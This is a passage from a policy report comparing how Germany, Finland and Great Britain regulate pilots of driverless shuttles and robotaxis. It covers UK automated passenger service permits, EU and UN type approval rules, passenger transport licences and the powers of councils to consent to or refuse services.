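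### Applications and permits in late 2026

Applications opened on 22 May 2026. Uber, Waymo and Wayve expressed interest in offering services in the government's announcement, *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026), but it names no applicants. Wayve spoke only of bringing its "supervised" service to market that year. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Waymo was aiming for a London passenger service by the third quarter, and that Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had also planned to take part in London with Uber and Lyft.

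The first service to carry paying passengers, run by Uber and Wayve, started in London on 3 September under the older private hire rules, with a licensed driver at the wheel of every car. Transport for London had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver remains legally responsible throughout the journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Neither company had the separate permit for driverless operation, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. On 4 September, Popa reported that no operator in London had finished even the first stage of the permit process.

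In October, Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, counted a couple of dozen vehicles on test in the capital, all still with safety drivers. Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic, describes overtaking one that had stopped in a single-lane street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. A London Assembly committee wrote in the same month that no fully autonomous passenger service had started in Europe. This overlooks the buses without safety drivers in Tampere, unless the committee counted their remote staff as drivers, but it is consistent with London having no permitted service. Britain appears not to have issued a permit by early December.

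Because of the slow start, nobody can yet say how strictly VCA applies the competent and careful standard or how long an application takes. The slow start does not prove that the 2026 pilot scheme is too strict, since a company needs time to assemble a safety case and six months is a short time to assess a new kind of vehicle.

The government still has to write much of the secondary legislation for the full Act. A call for evidence closed in March 2026, and officials want to use experience from the 2026 pilot scheme when they draft the regulations. These will cover operator licensing and vehicle authorisation, which will take over the role of listing. The government also plans to introduce fees for APS permits. For Ohmio and other shuttle makers, the approval rules for vehicles without conventional controls matter just as much, because authorising a shuttle's software is of no use if the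 shuttle cannot be registered. If few companies complete the present process before the drafting is finished, officials will have little British evidence from vehicles without a safety driver on which to base the permanent rules.

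## European and UN approval of automated vehicles beyond test fleets

Even after a successful pilot, a shuttle maker needs type approval to sell fleets to other cities. German test permits and Finnish test plate certificates last for a limited time, a British vehicle special order (VSO) covers only the vehicles listed in it, and none of these can be converted into permission for a fleet.

A regular service can start earlier on a small scale. Nysse, the regional transport authority in Tampere, buys the line 301 bus service from the company Remoted under what Nordisk Bil describes as a genuine commercial contract. But the two Finnish permissions that could cover those buses apply to individual vehicles in Finland, so Remoted could not use either to run the same bus in Hamburg.

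### The EU regulation of 2022

The EU has had rules for approving driverless vehicles since August 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the automated driving system (ADS) of passenger and goods vehicles in three uses:

- carrying people or goods within a predefined area
- carrying them along a predefined route with a fixed start and end, which the regulation calls "hub-to-hub"
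- automated valet parking, in which a vehicle parks itself in a car park.

An on-demand service like Hamburg's ALIKE would fit the first use, and line 301 the second. A vehicle may have a driver's seat for manual driving, but it can switch between manual and automated driving only when stationary. In a pilot, by contrast, the safety driver must be able to take over while the vehicle is moving.

The regulation allows for an operator on board or in a control room, but the operator may not drive, which rules out the remote driving that staff in Milton Keynes could do in March 2026. The operator can instruct the vehicle to make a safe stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After an emergency stop, the operator can also request that the ADS move the vehicle to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. This could clear a blocked junction without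 sending anyone out, provided the ADS still worked well enough.

The manufacturer applies with an information document that describes the operational design domain (ODD), the sensors and maps, and anything outside the vehicle that the ADS depends on, such as a server or roadside equipment. The document also explains how the ADS handles faults, when it requests operator assistance, and how the manufacturer concluded that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

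In the EU definition, "unreasonable risk" means a higher overall risk to passengers and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose "in comparable transportation services and situations". A shuttle would therefore presumably be compared with a bus driven by a professional on similar streets, not with the average car. The EU definition calls for a comparison with existing services, whereas the British standard of a competent and careful driver describes an ideal. A manufacturer may struggle to find good accident data for this comparison when a service covers only a few streets.

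The manufacturer must test the ADS in nominal, critical and failure scenarios. At a pedestrian crossing, a nominal scenario might be a person waiting at the kerb and then walking across. In a critical scenario, the same person crosses while low sun dazzles the cameras. In a failure scenario, a camera stops working as the shuttle approaches.

The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the ADS against the technical specifications. It also examines the manufacturer's procedures for finding and controlling risks (its safety management system) and judges whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must report data on how they perform.

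An approval under the regulation covers only the ADS, and the rest of the vehicle must meet the requirements for whole-vehicle approval. Member states keep the right to regulate how automated vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport. They do not have to define operating areas in advance, so Germany's area approval is a national choice. Finland can likewise keep requiring a driver for a vehicle that the EU rules treat as fully automated.

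### The limit of 1,500 vehicles

The EU approves driverless vehicles only as a small series. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type may be registered across the EU in a year. In return, the scheme exempts them from some of the ordinary type approval rules.

No single city is likely to reach this limit, which would allow 75 fleets a year of 20 vehicles, the maximum planned for ALIKE. The limit matters more to manufacturers, because they must recover the cost of developing and approving an ADS from a small number of sales. It will affect a carmaker with a high-volume factory sooner than a shuttle company.

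In 2022 the Commission planned to adopt the requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. So far it has done so only for valet parking. The March 2026 amendment added the technical requirements, under which a parking vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), published on 2 June, then added valet parking to the list for approval in unlimited series. Driverless buses on city streets are still subject to the production limit.

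One change in the March amendment does affect shuttles. A manufacturer must now make arrangements with every organisation that helps to develop, build or deploy its ADS, so that the safety management system covers their work too. Shuttle projects often divide this work among several organisations. The bus on line 301, for example, came from New Zealand, its software was written in Tampere, and Remoted operates it. A manufacturer seeking EU approval for such a vehicle would have to show how reports of faults get from the operator to the software developers.

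The automotive package that the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025 would not change the limit. Valtioneuvosto (2026) lists the changes in the package's simplification proposals in a memorandum to the Finnish parliament, and none concerns automated driving systems. It mentions automation only as one reason why vehicle rules need to be consistent. The main changes concern tachographs and speed limiters for electric vans, emission tests, noise rules, charging equipment and a new class of small electric car. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives a similar summary.

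Three committees of the European Parliament backed the simplification rules on 4 November 2026 by 105 votes to 39, with 21 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026) reports that members added safety requirements, such as a system that detects a child left in a car. The full parliament was to vote in December, though shuttle makers have little reason to follow the result.

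### UN Regulation 185: adopted in June, not yet in force

Manufacturers hoping for larger fleets are looking to the United Nations. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, voted twice on the same set of rules, because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle standards. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part in one vote and supported the rules unanimously. In the other vote, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to the 1998 Agreement.

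UN Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 Agreement, is the relevant one for Hamburg, Helsinki and Milton Keynes. Parties to that agreement recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 Agreement has no mutual recognition, and Sidley explains that each country has to put the rules made under it into effect through its own procedures.

After the June vote on Regulation 185, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the text on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and take effect on the same day, probably at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13 of the 62) object. That many objections are unlikely, because the June vote was unanimous.

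Kirsi Miettinen, a legislative counsellor at Finland's transport ministry, told Nordisk Bil that she expected the UN to finalise the rules early in 2027, when the period for objecting to the June text ends. The British guidance of March 2026 refers to a draft because WP.29 did not vote until June. In March the draft still had passages in square brackets for negotiators to settle, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A company that began preparing a British application in the spring should check its evidence against the June text.

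### How the UN assessment works

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the main parts of the draft's assessment. The safety management system must cover development, production, deployment and the period after deployment, and it is subject to an audit. The manufacturer must also show that its tests are credible, whether in simulation, on a track or on public roads. It then submits a safety case.

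A manufacturer might claim, for example, that its shuttle can stop for a child who runs out from behind a parked van. Its argument could be that the shuttle slows down beside parked vehicles and detects a child early enough to brake. The evidence might be several thousand simulated cases and a few dozen track tests with a dummy. If the simulated shuttle brakes harder than the real one, the simulations prove little, however many there are. The credibility of the tests therefore needs its own assessment.

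According to UN News, manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road after approval, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. If shuttles in service repeatedly braked too late beside parked vans, those reports would contradict the claim in the safety case.

Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules, told WP.29 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria. This stops a developer from simply tuning its software to pass a fixed list of tests, but two competent authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

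Mutual recognition makes such differences more serious. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A lenient assessment in one country could therefore allow a poorly tested vehicle to be sold in many others whose authorities had no part in examining it.

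UN experts are trying to make practice more uniform. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes draft guidance, due for discussion in September, on what evidence manufacturers should provide. GlobalAutoRegs' *Workshops on ADS Implementation* (2026) reports that a workshop on implementing the rules, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan, first met on 15 October. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology". That seems right, since no authority has yet granted an approval under them.

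In June, WP.29 also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they work for vehicles with an ADS, including those without ordinary driver controls. For makers of purpose-built shuttles, these amendments may be just as important as the other June decision, because rules that assume a driver's seat have been an obstacle in all three countries.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the expert groups that prepared the amendments thought urban shuttles might need consideration as a vehicle category in future, and that some work on crash safety was unfinished. Finland had already encountered the gap over shuttles in 2022.

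### What approval would change in each country

| | Effect of international approval or rules | Still needed to carry passengers without a driver on board |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | EU type approval can replace the KBA's operating permit | Approved operating area, technical supervisor, registration and passenger licence |
| Finland | EU type approval lets the owner register the vehicle, but it must have a driver | A responsible driver outside the vehicle, or a new act of parliament, and a passenger licence |
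| Great Britain | Assessors use the draft UN regulation as a benchmark | Vehicle approval, VSO, listing as self-driving and automated passenger services (APS) permit |

Germany is the best prepared of the three countries. HOLON could apply for EU approval instead of the national permit and offer the same model to operators in other member states, but the limit of 1,500 vehicles would apply. Even once UN Regulation 185 is in force, the limit probably won't be lifted until the Commission adds other driverless vehicles to its list for unlimited series, as it did for valet parking.

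In Finland, Kirsi Miettinen expects automated vehicles with EU type approval to appear on public roads around 2028. She considers international vehicle regulation decisive because, without it, such vehicles could not arrive in significant numbers. Her view is reasonable for a country with no large car industry. But small-series approval has been available since 2022, so Finland is waiting for manufacturers as well as for rules. It also still has no act of its own on automated vehicles.

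Great Britain is outside the EU system, so an EU approval granted in Germany has no automatic effect in Milton Keynes, but it belongs to the 1958 Agreement. If it applies Regulation 185 from the start, it should in principle accept another country's UN approval of an ADS, which would spare a manufacturer part of the technical assessment.

CTV News reports that under the 1958 Agreement vehicles made in one country can be sold in the others "without further controls". This applies at most to technical approval, because the British pilot scheme of 2026 also assesses the operator and the particular service. An approval based on tests in Hamburg would also provide little evidence of how well a vehicle drives on the left.

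### Test permits stop at the border

A prototype cannot use any of these routes until it is ready for approval. Until then it depends on national test rules, and a permit from one country is not valid in another.

*A barrier to innovation* (Pattinson and Chen, 2019) found that no European countries recognised each other's test permits. At the time, all three cities were running or preparing shuttle trials. Some countries had hardly any formal procedure, and Cyprus had none. Britain let testers certify themselves, while Germany and the Netherlands required explicit permission.

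Even a national permit could involve many authorities. In the Netherlands, the vehicle authority negotiated on the applicant's behalf with whichever of the 225 provincial and municipal authorities the route affected, and each could refuse to take part. The vehicle authority would consider an exemption from another country, but only case by case and if the evidence was good. Austria's ministry considered applications four times a year, and the tester also had to inform the province and consult the municipalities.

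The European projects that Pattinson and Chen examined, including a series of truck platooning trials, had to repeat this process in every country they crossed. The researchers argued that the effort discouraged ambitious tests and deprived developers of useful experience. A vehicle that drives through several countries meets different weather, road signs and local habits, which could expose weaknesses in its software. Pattinson and Chen proposed a Europe-wide scheme to exempt prototypes from type approval, with regional organisations coordinating tests in border areas.

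The details of Pattinson and Chen's account are now out of date. Germany, for example, has since moved test permits from the states to the KBA. Their argument also suits long-distance trucks better than city shuttles, which rarely cross a national border. Shuttle makers usually have the problem of repeating a trial in a second city abroad. But Pattinson and Chen also noticed that the Commission was preparing a common exemption for commercial vehicles that left out prototypes. The 2022 regulation followed that course, and prototypes still have no equivalent. Bliq, for example, needed separate permission for Finland in 2026 despite its approval in Estonia.

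Mutual recognition would be hard to introduce because the national rules differ on important points, such as whether the base vehicle needs approval and whether someone must be on site. If Germany recognised Finnish permits as they are, foreign testers could do things in Hamburg that German testers cannot. The countries would first have to agree on common minimum rules, and at least one would have to make concessions.

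### The declaration on cross-border test beds

At a meeting of EU transport ministers on 8 June 2026, Finland joined a declaration by a group of EU member states supporting large cross-border test beds. According to Valtioneuvosto, the aim is to promote testing of automated driving systems within the EU. Nordisk Bil adds that the project is part of the Commission's action plan for the car industry and is meant to produce harmonised procedures for approving cross-border tests.

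The number of participants is uncertain. Nordisk Bil reports 13 full members but names 17 countries: Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The list may include observers, a status Finland held until June. Germany and Finland, the two EU countries with pilots described here, are both on the list, so they are at least taking part in the same project.

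The European Commission's *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities* reports 39 expressions of interest from city-led partnerships that want to introduce autonomous passenger transport. If the participating countries agreed on one application form and one format for test data, a partnership between cities in two of them could prepare most of its paperwork once for both.

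The declaration is so far a political commitment and has not changed national law. HOLON would need Finnish test plates to test its shuttle in Pasila, even with a valid KBA permit, and a Finnish developer would need a KBA permit to test in Hamburg.

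## Passenger transport licences and the powers of the city

Passenger transport law may apply once members of the public board a test shuttle. It exists because passengers cannot check for themselves whether an operator is solvent, competent or honest. Charging a fare usually brings in the stricter rules, but the three countries differ on when those rules apply. Cities also get much of their formal power over pilots from this law, since local authorities have long licensed taxis and organised buses.

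### The German Passenger Transport Act

Germany's Passenger Transport Act (*Personenbeförderungsgesetz*, PBefG) applies to anyone who carries people by road for payment or as a business. It exempts free rides in passenger cars, which it defines as vehicles for no more than nine people including the driver. MOIA's vans are small enough, so its free rides in Hamburg could in principle fall outside the Act. However, the Act also counts an indirect economic advantage as payment, and a company that gives free rides to prepare a commercial service might find it hard to deny that it expects such an advantage. Hochbahn's HOLON urban carries up to 15 passengers, which makes it too large for the exemption.

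To get a licence, an operator must show that its business is safe and financially capable, and that the people running it are reliable and have the necessary professional knowledge. The type of licence depends on the service.

| Licence | Service | Vehicles | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled service (section 42) | Regular route with fixed stops | Buses or cars | Authority approves the route, timetable and fares |
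| On-demand public transport (section 44) | Booked rides between set stops in a defined area, with no fixed route | Buses or cars | Public transport fares, with a possible flat surcharge |
| Pooled on-demand service (section 50) | Booked rides that combine passengers going the same way | Passenger cars only | Quota for shared rides in urban areas, minimum fares, possible limits on area and hours |

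Parliament added the two on-demand licences in 2021. A service with no fixed route, like ALIKE, could use the section 44 licence for both of its vehicle types. The pooled licence would suit MOIA's vans but not the HOLON urban, which is legally a bus. The authority must keep minimum fares for pooled services clearly above public transport fares, so a company that wants to charge bus fares needs the section 44 licence and the cooperation of the public transport authority.

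A scheduled licence obliges the operator to run the service and, in general, to carry everyone who wants to travel. These duties are hard to meet with a prototype that has to stop in heavy snow. Section 2(7), the experimental clause, lets the licensing authority approve departures from the Act for up to five years to test new types of service or vehicle, provided that they do not conflict with public transport interests. Before the pooled licence existed, Hamburg used this clause to license MOIA's ride-pooling service, which opened in 2019 with human drivers.

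The clause covers only passenger transport law. Hamburg could use it to excuse an operator from running a shuttle in snow, but not to waive the safety driver that the federal test permit requires.

### The Finnish licence and the regional buyer

Whether a company charges fares matters more legally in Finland, where the Act on Transport Services requires a Traficom licence to carry people commercially in return for payment. A company that gives free rides purely as research has a good argument that it needs no licence. The argument is weaker if a city pays the company to run the service, because the company is then earning money from passenger transport even though nobody buys a ticket.

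The Act, most of which took effect in 2018, abolished the older route licences and the quotas on taxi licences. A licensed company can therefore start a bus route or a taxi service without the city's approval. If the company used automated vehicles on test plates, Traficom would examine the trial, but no Finnish authority would decide whether Helsinki needed another shuttle or had too many robotaxis.

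Most buses in Helsinki run under contract to the Helsinki Regional Transport Authority (HSL), which the city owns together with neighbouring municipalities. HSL plans the routes, sets the fares and pays private companies to operate the buses. It can specify in a contract what type of vehicle must be used, or buy an automated feeder service, as Tampere's regional authority did for line 301.

EU law generally requires authorities to put bus contracts out to tender. Under Regulation 1370/2007, unless national law forbids it, an authority may award a contract directly if it is worth less than one million euros a year or covers less than 300,000 kilometres a year. Six shuttles that each averaged 16 km/h for eight hours a day would cover about 280,000 kilometres a year, so a typical pilot would qualify. A direct award would save time, but HSL would learn less about what other suppliers could offer.

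### British licences before and after May 2026

According to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities, operators in Britain could run a trial as a passenger transport service only if they held the ordinary licence for that service. The licence required depends mainly on the vehicle and how passengers pay.

A vehicle that carries more than eight passengers "for hire or reward" is a public service vehicle. Its operator needs a licence from a traffic commissioner, a regional regulator of bus and lorry companies, and must normally register each local route. Smaller vehicles usually come under taxi or private hire law. Under that law, the vehicle and driver need council licences, as does the company that takes the bookings for private hire. A small vehicle can also count as a public service vehicle if its passengers pay separate fares. The Ohmio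 shuttle in Milton Keynes has eight seats, which puts it at the upper limit for smaller vehicles.

"Hire or reward" includes indirect payment as well as tickets. Guests still pay for a hotel shuttle, for example, if its cost is included in the room price. There is a stronger case that rides free to everyone, such as those the council planned in Milton Keynes, do not need these licences.

The automated passenger services (APS) permit is an alternative. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, the regulations completing the scheme took effect on 15 May 2026. They needed no vote because they followed the "made negative" procedure (UK Parliament, *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026*, 2026). The House of Lords committee that examines secondary legislation drew them to the House's special attention on 19 May, four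 days after they took effect.

Section 82 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines an automated passenger service as any service that carries passengers in a road vehicle designed or adapted to travel autonomously, or in a vehicle on trial with the aim of developing one. The definition does not mention a fare. While the operator keeps to the areas and vehicles in its permit, the law does not treat the vehicle as a taxi, private hire vehicle or bus for any purpose.

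The definition includes trials, so an operator can apply for an APS permit for a shuttle with a safety driver, even though the rest of the 2026 pilot scheme excludes such shuttles. If a permitted service resembles a taxi or private hire service, its safety drivers must hold a taxi or private hire driver's licence, which requires enhanced criminal record checks and a medical assessment. For a bus-like service, the government expects only a basic criminal record check.

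Operators can still choose the older licences, as Uber and Wayve did in London. The government expects the permit to become effectively compulsory for driverless passenger services once the rest of the Act is in force. Until then, a project that already holds a bus licence and keeps its safety driver has little reason to switch to the permit.

### What an applicant must show

The Department for Transport sets four general tests for an APS permit:

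- **Good repute.** DVSA considers criminal convictions, experience of running passenger services, and whether any authority has suspended or withdrawn the applicant's earlier licences.
- **Financial standing.** The applicant needs enough money, readily available, to run the service throughout the permit. Accounts, a certified bank balance or a financial guarantee can serve as evidence.
- **Operational competence.** An operational plan describes the routes or area, the control centre, insurance, staff training, complaints and what happens when the service cannot run.
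- **Safety assurance.** A deployment safety plan deals with the risks of carrying passengers, including evacuation, disruptive people and help during an incident.

The guidance sets no minimum sum for financial standing, so DVSA can treat a two-vehicle shuttle project differently from a national taxi company. The permit holder remains responsible even if it hires another company to run the control room or clean the vehicles. In a project like StreetCAV, with a council, a consultancy and a manufacturer, the partners would have to decide which of them could pass all four tests.

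DVSA inspects the vehicles before the service starts, but it leaves the assessment of the automated driving to VCA.

The regulations allow permits of up to five years, the same maximum as for private hire operators, but the first permits the government issues will last about 12 to 18 months. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) reports that 86 of the 137 people and organisations who answered a question about shorter initial permits supported them. Supporters said the technology is changing quickly, while one bus operator defended the five-year maximum, saying companies need time to recover their investment.

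A permit holder can apply for renewal between six and two months before the permit expires. With a 12-month permit, the service will have run for at most six months when the holder can first apply, so the first renewal may be based on very little evidence. If DVSA is late with its decision, the existing permit continues, up to the five-year maximum.

### Accessibility and safeguarding

A bus driver lowers the ramp, waits until a passenger has sat down and notices when somebody is lost or frightened. The operator of a driverless service has to provide that help in another way or explain why its passengers do not need it.

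Under section 87 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must consider how far granting a permit would improve understanding of the design of automated services for older and disabled passengers. Each permit must also require its holder to publish reports on the steps it takes to meet these passengers' needs and to safeguard passengers in general. The first duty allows DVSA to give weight to what would be learned from a pilot, even if the vehicle is imperfect, but does not guarantee wheelchair users a place on the shuttle.

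In its guidance, the Department for Transport asks applicants to cover the booking platform, contact with staff, assistance dogs, emergency procedures, and how people with limited mobility get in and out, including when the service breaks down. An operator must record and investigate every problem that a disabled passenger raises on these points. The plan has to cover more than the normal stops, because a passenger in a wheelchair who can use the ramp at the station may be unable to leave if the vehicle makes an emergency stop beside a high kerb.

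In June 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that detailed requirements in regulations would be counterproductive for innovative services, according to Westminster Brief's *Self-driving Vehicles* (2025). The government preferred guidance and enforceable permit conditions, and it has set up an advisory panel on accessibility. This flexibility suits unfamiliar vehicle designs, but some existing accessibility duties apply specifically to taxis, private hire vehicles or buses, and a vehicle in a permitted service legally counts as none of these. DVSA therefore has to write equivalent duties into the permit if it wants them to continue.

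One council responding to the government's consultation wanted operators to publish how often automated ramps and audio-visual information worked. That would be more useful than a statement that the vehicle has a ramp, because a passenger who depends on the ramp cannot travel when it fails.

On safeguarding, one council asked who would look for signs of exploitation in a vehicle with no driver. Many councils train taxi drivers to recognise these signs, such as a child travelling under pressure from an adult. The Department for Transport suggests cameras, panic buttons, staff training and limits on carrying children. Cameras can help staff respond to a call, but a person watching many screens will probably miss things that a driver would notice in conversation.

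German and Finnish law deal with accessibility through general transport rules. Under the PBefG, local transport plans had to aim for full accessibility by 2022, although planners may specify and justify exceptions. The Act also sets a guideline that 5 per cent of a pooled operator's vehicles should be accessible in fleets of 20 or more. MOIA and Hochbahn each have ten vehicles in ALIKE, so the guideline would not apply to fleets of that size. In Finland, the Act on Transport Services requires operators to publish essential information about their services, including accessibility, in a form that other companies' travel apps can use. This helps passengers find out whether a shuttle has a ramp but does not oblige the operator to fit one.

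### Consent within six weeks

British councils can veto some APS permits. If a service would need a taxi or private hire licence if a human were driving, DVSA must obtain consent from every taxi licensing authority in whose area the service would operate. If the service resembles a local bus and runs in an area where a public body franchises the buses, that body must consent. Under franchising, the public body decides which services run and contracts companies to provide them.

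DVSA asks the authority for consent after the applicant has submitted its proposal. The authority then has six weeks, starting on the day of the request, to consent or refuse. The law treats it as having consented if it does not answer or if it refuses without giving written reasons.

Suppose a company proposes 15 automated taxis for a city centre and the council would accept only ten. Once the formal request arrives, the council has six weeks to accept the proposal as submitted or refuse it, so any change to the number has to be agreed in the informal talks beforehand. These talks have no time limit, and *Automated passenger service permits* advises councils to use them to explain what changes they want.

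The six-week limit protects applicants from a council that never replies, but it is short for an authority that needs a committee decision, advice from its highways team and a meeting with disabled residents. Because silence counts as consent, an understaffed council could also approve a service without assessing the application, though DVSA would still have to do so.

If the council refuses consent, the application ends. The Act provides no specific appeal, but an applicant can complain through the council's own procedures or ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful. The council must consent again if the permit holder wants to change the permit, for example by adding vehicles. The council cannot suspend or withdraw a permit itself, but DVSA can do so without the council's consent.

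DVSA must consult any traffic authority or emergency service that a permit would substantially affect, and may add conditions in response. A traffic authority cannot block the permit, but it can ask DVSA to exclude, for example, a pick-up point outside a school.

### Which rule would apply in Milton Keynes

Milton Keynes City Council licenses taxis, so a taxi-like automated service would need its consent. The council also manages local roads, and DVSA would probably consult it as the traffic authority. For a bus-like service, the council would only have the right to be consulted, unless the city's buses came under a franchising scheme.

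In March 2026 the Department for Transport listed London and Greater Manchester as the only areas with bus franchising authorities, so Milton Keynes had no veto over bus-like services. Outside London, the Act gives an English authority this veto only if a franchising scheme covers the area, so the legal power to create a scheme is not enough. If a new combined authority for the region introduced one, that authority would hold the veto instead of the city council. Existing permits would remain valid.

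In March 2026 Ohmio's shuttles drove a loop with fixed stops, which looks like a bus service. The booking app that the council sought in July makes the classification less clear. If passengers could hire a whole eight-seat shuttle for a journey of their choice, the service would resemble private hire and the council could refuse it. An app that only reserved seats on the existing loop would not change much. British law also recognises flexible bus services that take bookings, so DVSA would have to look at how the service worked in practice.

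Oddly, the council can veto a few automated taxis that might compete with local firms, but not a fixed shuttle line that could compete with the bus services it plans and partly pays for.

### What each city can refuse

| Decision | Hamburg | Helsinki | Milton Keynes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with a safety driver | KBA decides | Traficom decides, and the city has a say as road operator | No permit needed |
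| Streets for operation without a driver on board | City transport ministry approves or refuses | No separate approval of the streets | Council consulted on an APS permit if substantially affected |
| Passenger licence | City transport ministry decides | Traficom decides | DVSA decides, with the council's consent for a taxi-like service |
| Publicly funded service | City owns Hochbahn | City co-owns HSL | Council can sign contracts and seek grants |

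Of the three cities, Hamburg has by far the most power over driverless pilots. Its transport ministry, the Behörde für Verkehr und Mobilitätswende, is the state authority for operating areas and also issues passenger licences. A company that wanted to remove its safety drivers would need both approvals from the ministry. The ministry cannot refuse simply because it opposes robotaxis, since both decisions follow statutory criteria and a rejected applicant can go to court.

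The city also owns Hochbahn, which may one day apply to that ministry for an operating area. A competitor could reasonably ask whether the ministry would judge both companies by the same standard. Publishing the reasons for each decision would be a simple safeguard against unequal treatment.

Helsinki has little power to refuse a pilot, since a company with test plates and a passenger licence from Traficom needs no municipal licence. As road operator, the city can object when the company contacts it, and Traficom can take those objections into account. Helsinki can also influence which services the region buys as a member of HSL, but it shares that decision with its neighbours. A refusal by HSL would not stop a company that needed no public money.

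### Streets, contracts and grants

A city with a weak veto can still make a pilot easy or nearly impossible to run. All three cities control or strongly influence stops, parking and speed limits on local streets. A parking ban on a narrow street keeps delivery vans out of the shuttle's path. Without the ban, the shuttle may stop several times a day and wait for staff to help. Lowering the speed limit to 30 km/h reduces the difference in speed between a slow shuttle and the cars behind it.

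In Britain, most permanent changes of this kind require a traffic regulation order, for which the council must publish a proposal and consider objections. The council can also make an experimental order for up to 18 months, about as long as the first APS permits will last. In Hamburg, the police act as the local road traffic authority, so an operator must discuss signs and parking with them as well as emergencies, and needs to start well before the launch. Before granting a permit, DVSA consults the British police forces that the service would affect.

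Money has shaped the pilots at least as much as traffic signs:

- **Hamburg** used its ownership of Hochbahn to put shuttles into public transport, first in HafenCity and now in ALIKE.
- **Helsinki** used the joint purchase in the FABULOS project to get a complete service tested in Pasila, not just a vehicle.
- **Milton Keynes** led the grant-funded StreetCAV partnership, so the council could influence the route of a project for which it had no formal permit to refuse.

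A contract can be more precise than a licence. A city can pay only for shuttles with working ramps, require data on every intervention by staff, or end the contract if the service is too unreliable. These powers last only while the operator needs the city's money. Uber does not need a council grant to put a taxi on the road, so councils that have relied on partnerships with shuttle projects may find commercial robotaxi companies much harder to influence.

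### The British dispute over local control

The government consulted on the APS scheme from July to September 2025 and received 169 responses, half of them from individuals. Local authorities sent 25, companies and bodies in the automated vehicle sector sent nine, and taxi, private hire and bus operators sent nine. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures do not show how common each opinion is among all councils or companies, but each group explained what it wants in its written answers.

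Councils worried most about how a service would fit into their transport networks. They asked where vehicles would go between journeys, whether empty cars would add to congestion, and who would manage the kerb outside stations and shops. One asked what would happen if empty automated taxis used its bus lanes, which are open to all licensed vehicles. Others asked about fares, disabled passengers and people without smartphones. A national vehicle test cannot resolve these questions, because automated taxis that each drive perfectly can still block a bus stop if they all wait there.

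Developers wanted the rules to be as uniform as possible nationwide. They argued that they could not design vehicles or software separately for each city, and asked for standard forms and a single contact point in the department. They also feared that councils would repeat the safety assessment under another name. This would be hardest on small shuttle companies, which cannot afford to produce different test evidence for each council.

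Both groups wanted early talks and a standard procedure, and asked for examples of reasonable and unreasonable grounds for refusal. They disagreed mainly about how far local priorities should be able to change a service.

Councils also complained about cost. Of the 17 that answered a question about initially charging no application fee, 12 opposed this, most often because they wanted financial support for their work on consent decisions. The government has kept applications free for now.

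In its April 2026 reply, the Department for Transport left the veto in place. It declined to list acceptable grounds for using it because the Act gives the government no power to do so. Councils must act lawfully, fairly and reasonably, but they decide which factors matter. The department suggested that they consider local policy, gaps in existing transport, the effect on the taxi market and the impact on roads, and told them that they did not need to assess vehicle safety. It also rejected a compulsory checklist for the early talks and planned voluntary events where authorities could share experience.

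The national permit did not guarantee developers that two councils would treat the same service alike. Councils kept considerable freedom to refuse a taxi-like service but gained no power to attach their own conditions. A fixed list of grounds for refusal would have made decisions more predictable, though the government could hardly have written a good one before any council had dealt with a real application.

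London politicians want more powers over robotaxis. The London Assembly devoted much of its October 2026 report to the criteria for consent, including road danger, congestion and accessibility. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the Assembly's transport committee wants Transport for London to issue and withdraw permits and to limit fleet sizes under the rules planned for 2027.

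A power to withdraw permits would fill a gap, because congestion may appear only after a service has grown, but it would make investment riskier if the grounds were vague. A council can already limit fleet size to some extent, since a permit holder that asks to add vehicles needs fresh local consent. However, section 82 allows a permit to specify either individual vehicles or a description of them. If a permit named only a model, the operator might be able to add more cars of that model without asking, so a council that wants to limit the fleet should settle its size before consenting.

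## Roads, roadside equipment, maps and mobile networks

Even with city funding or a parking ban, a pilot needs streets that suit the vehicle. Project teams call this "infrastructure readiness", a term that covers features ranging from lane markings to the phone signal. In their reports, they often describe every shortcoming as a regulatory barrier, although the law requires only a few of these features.

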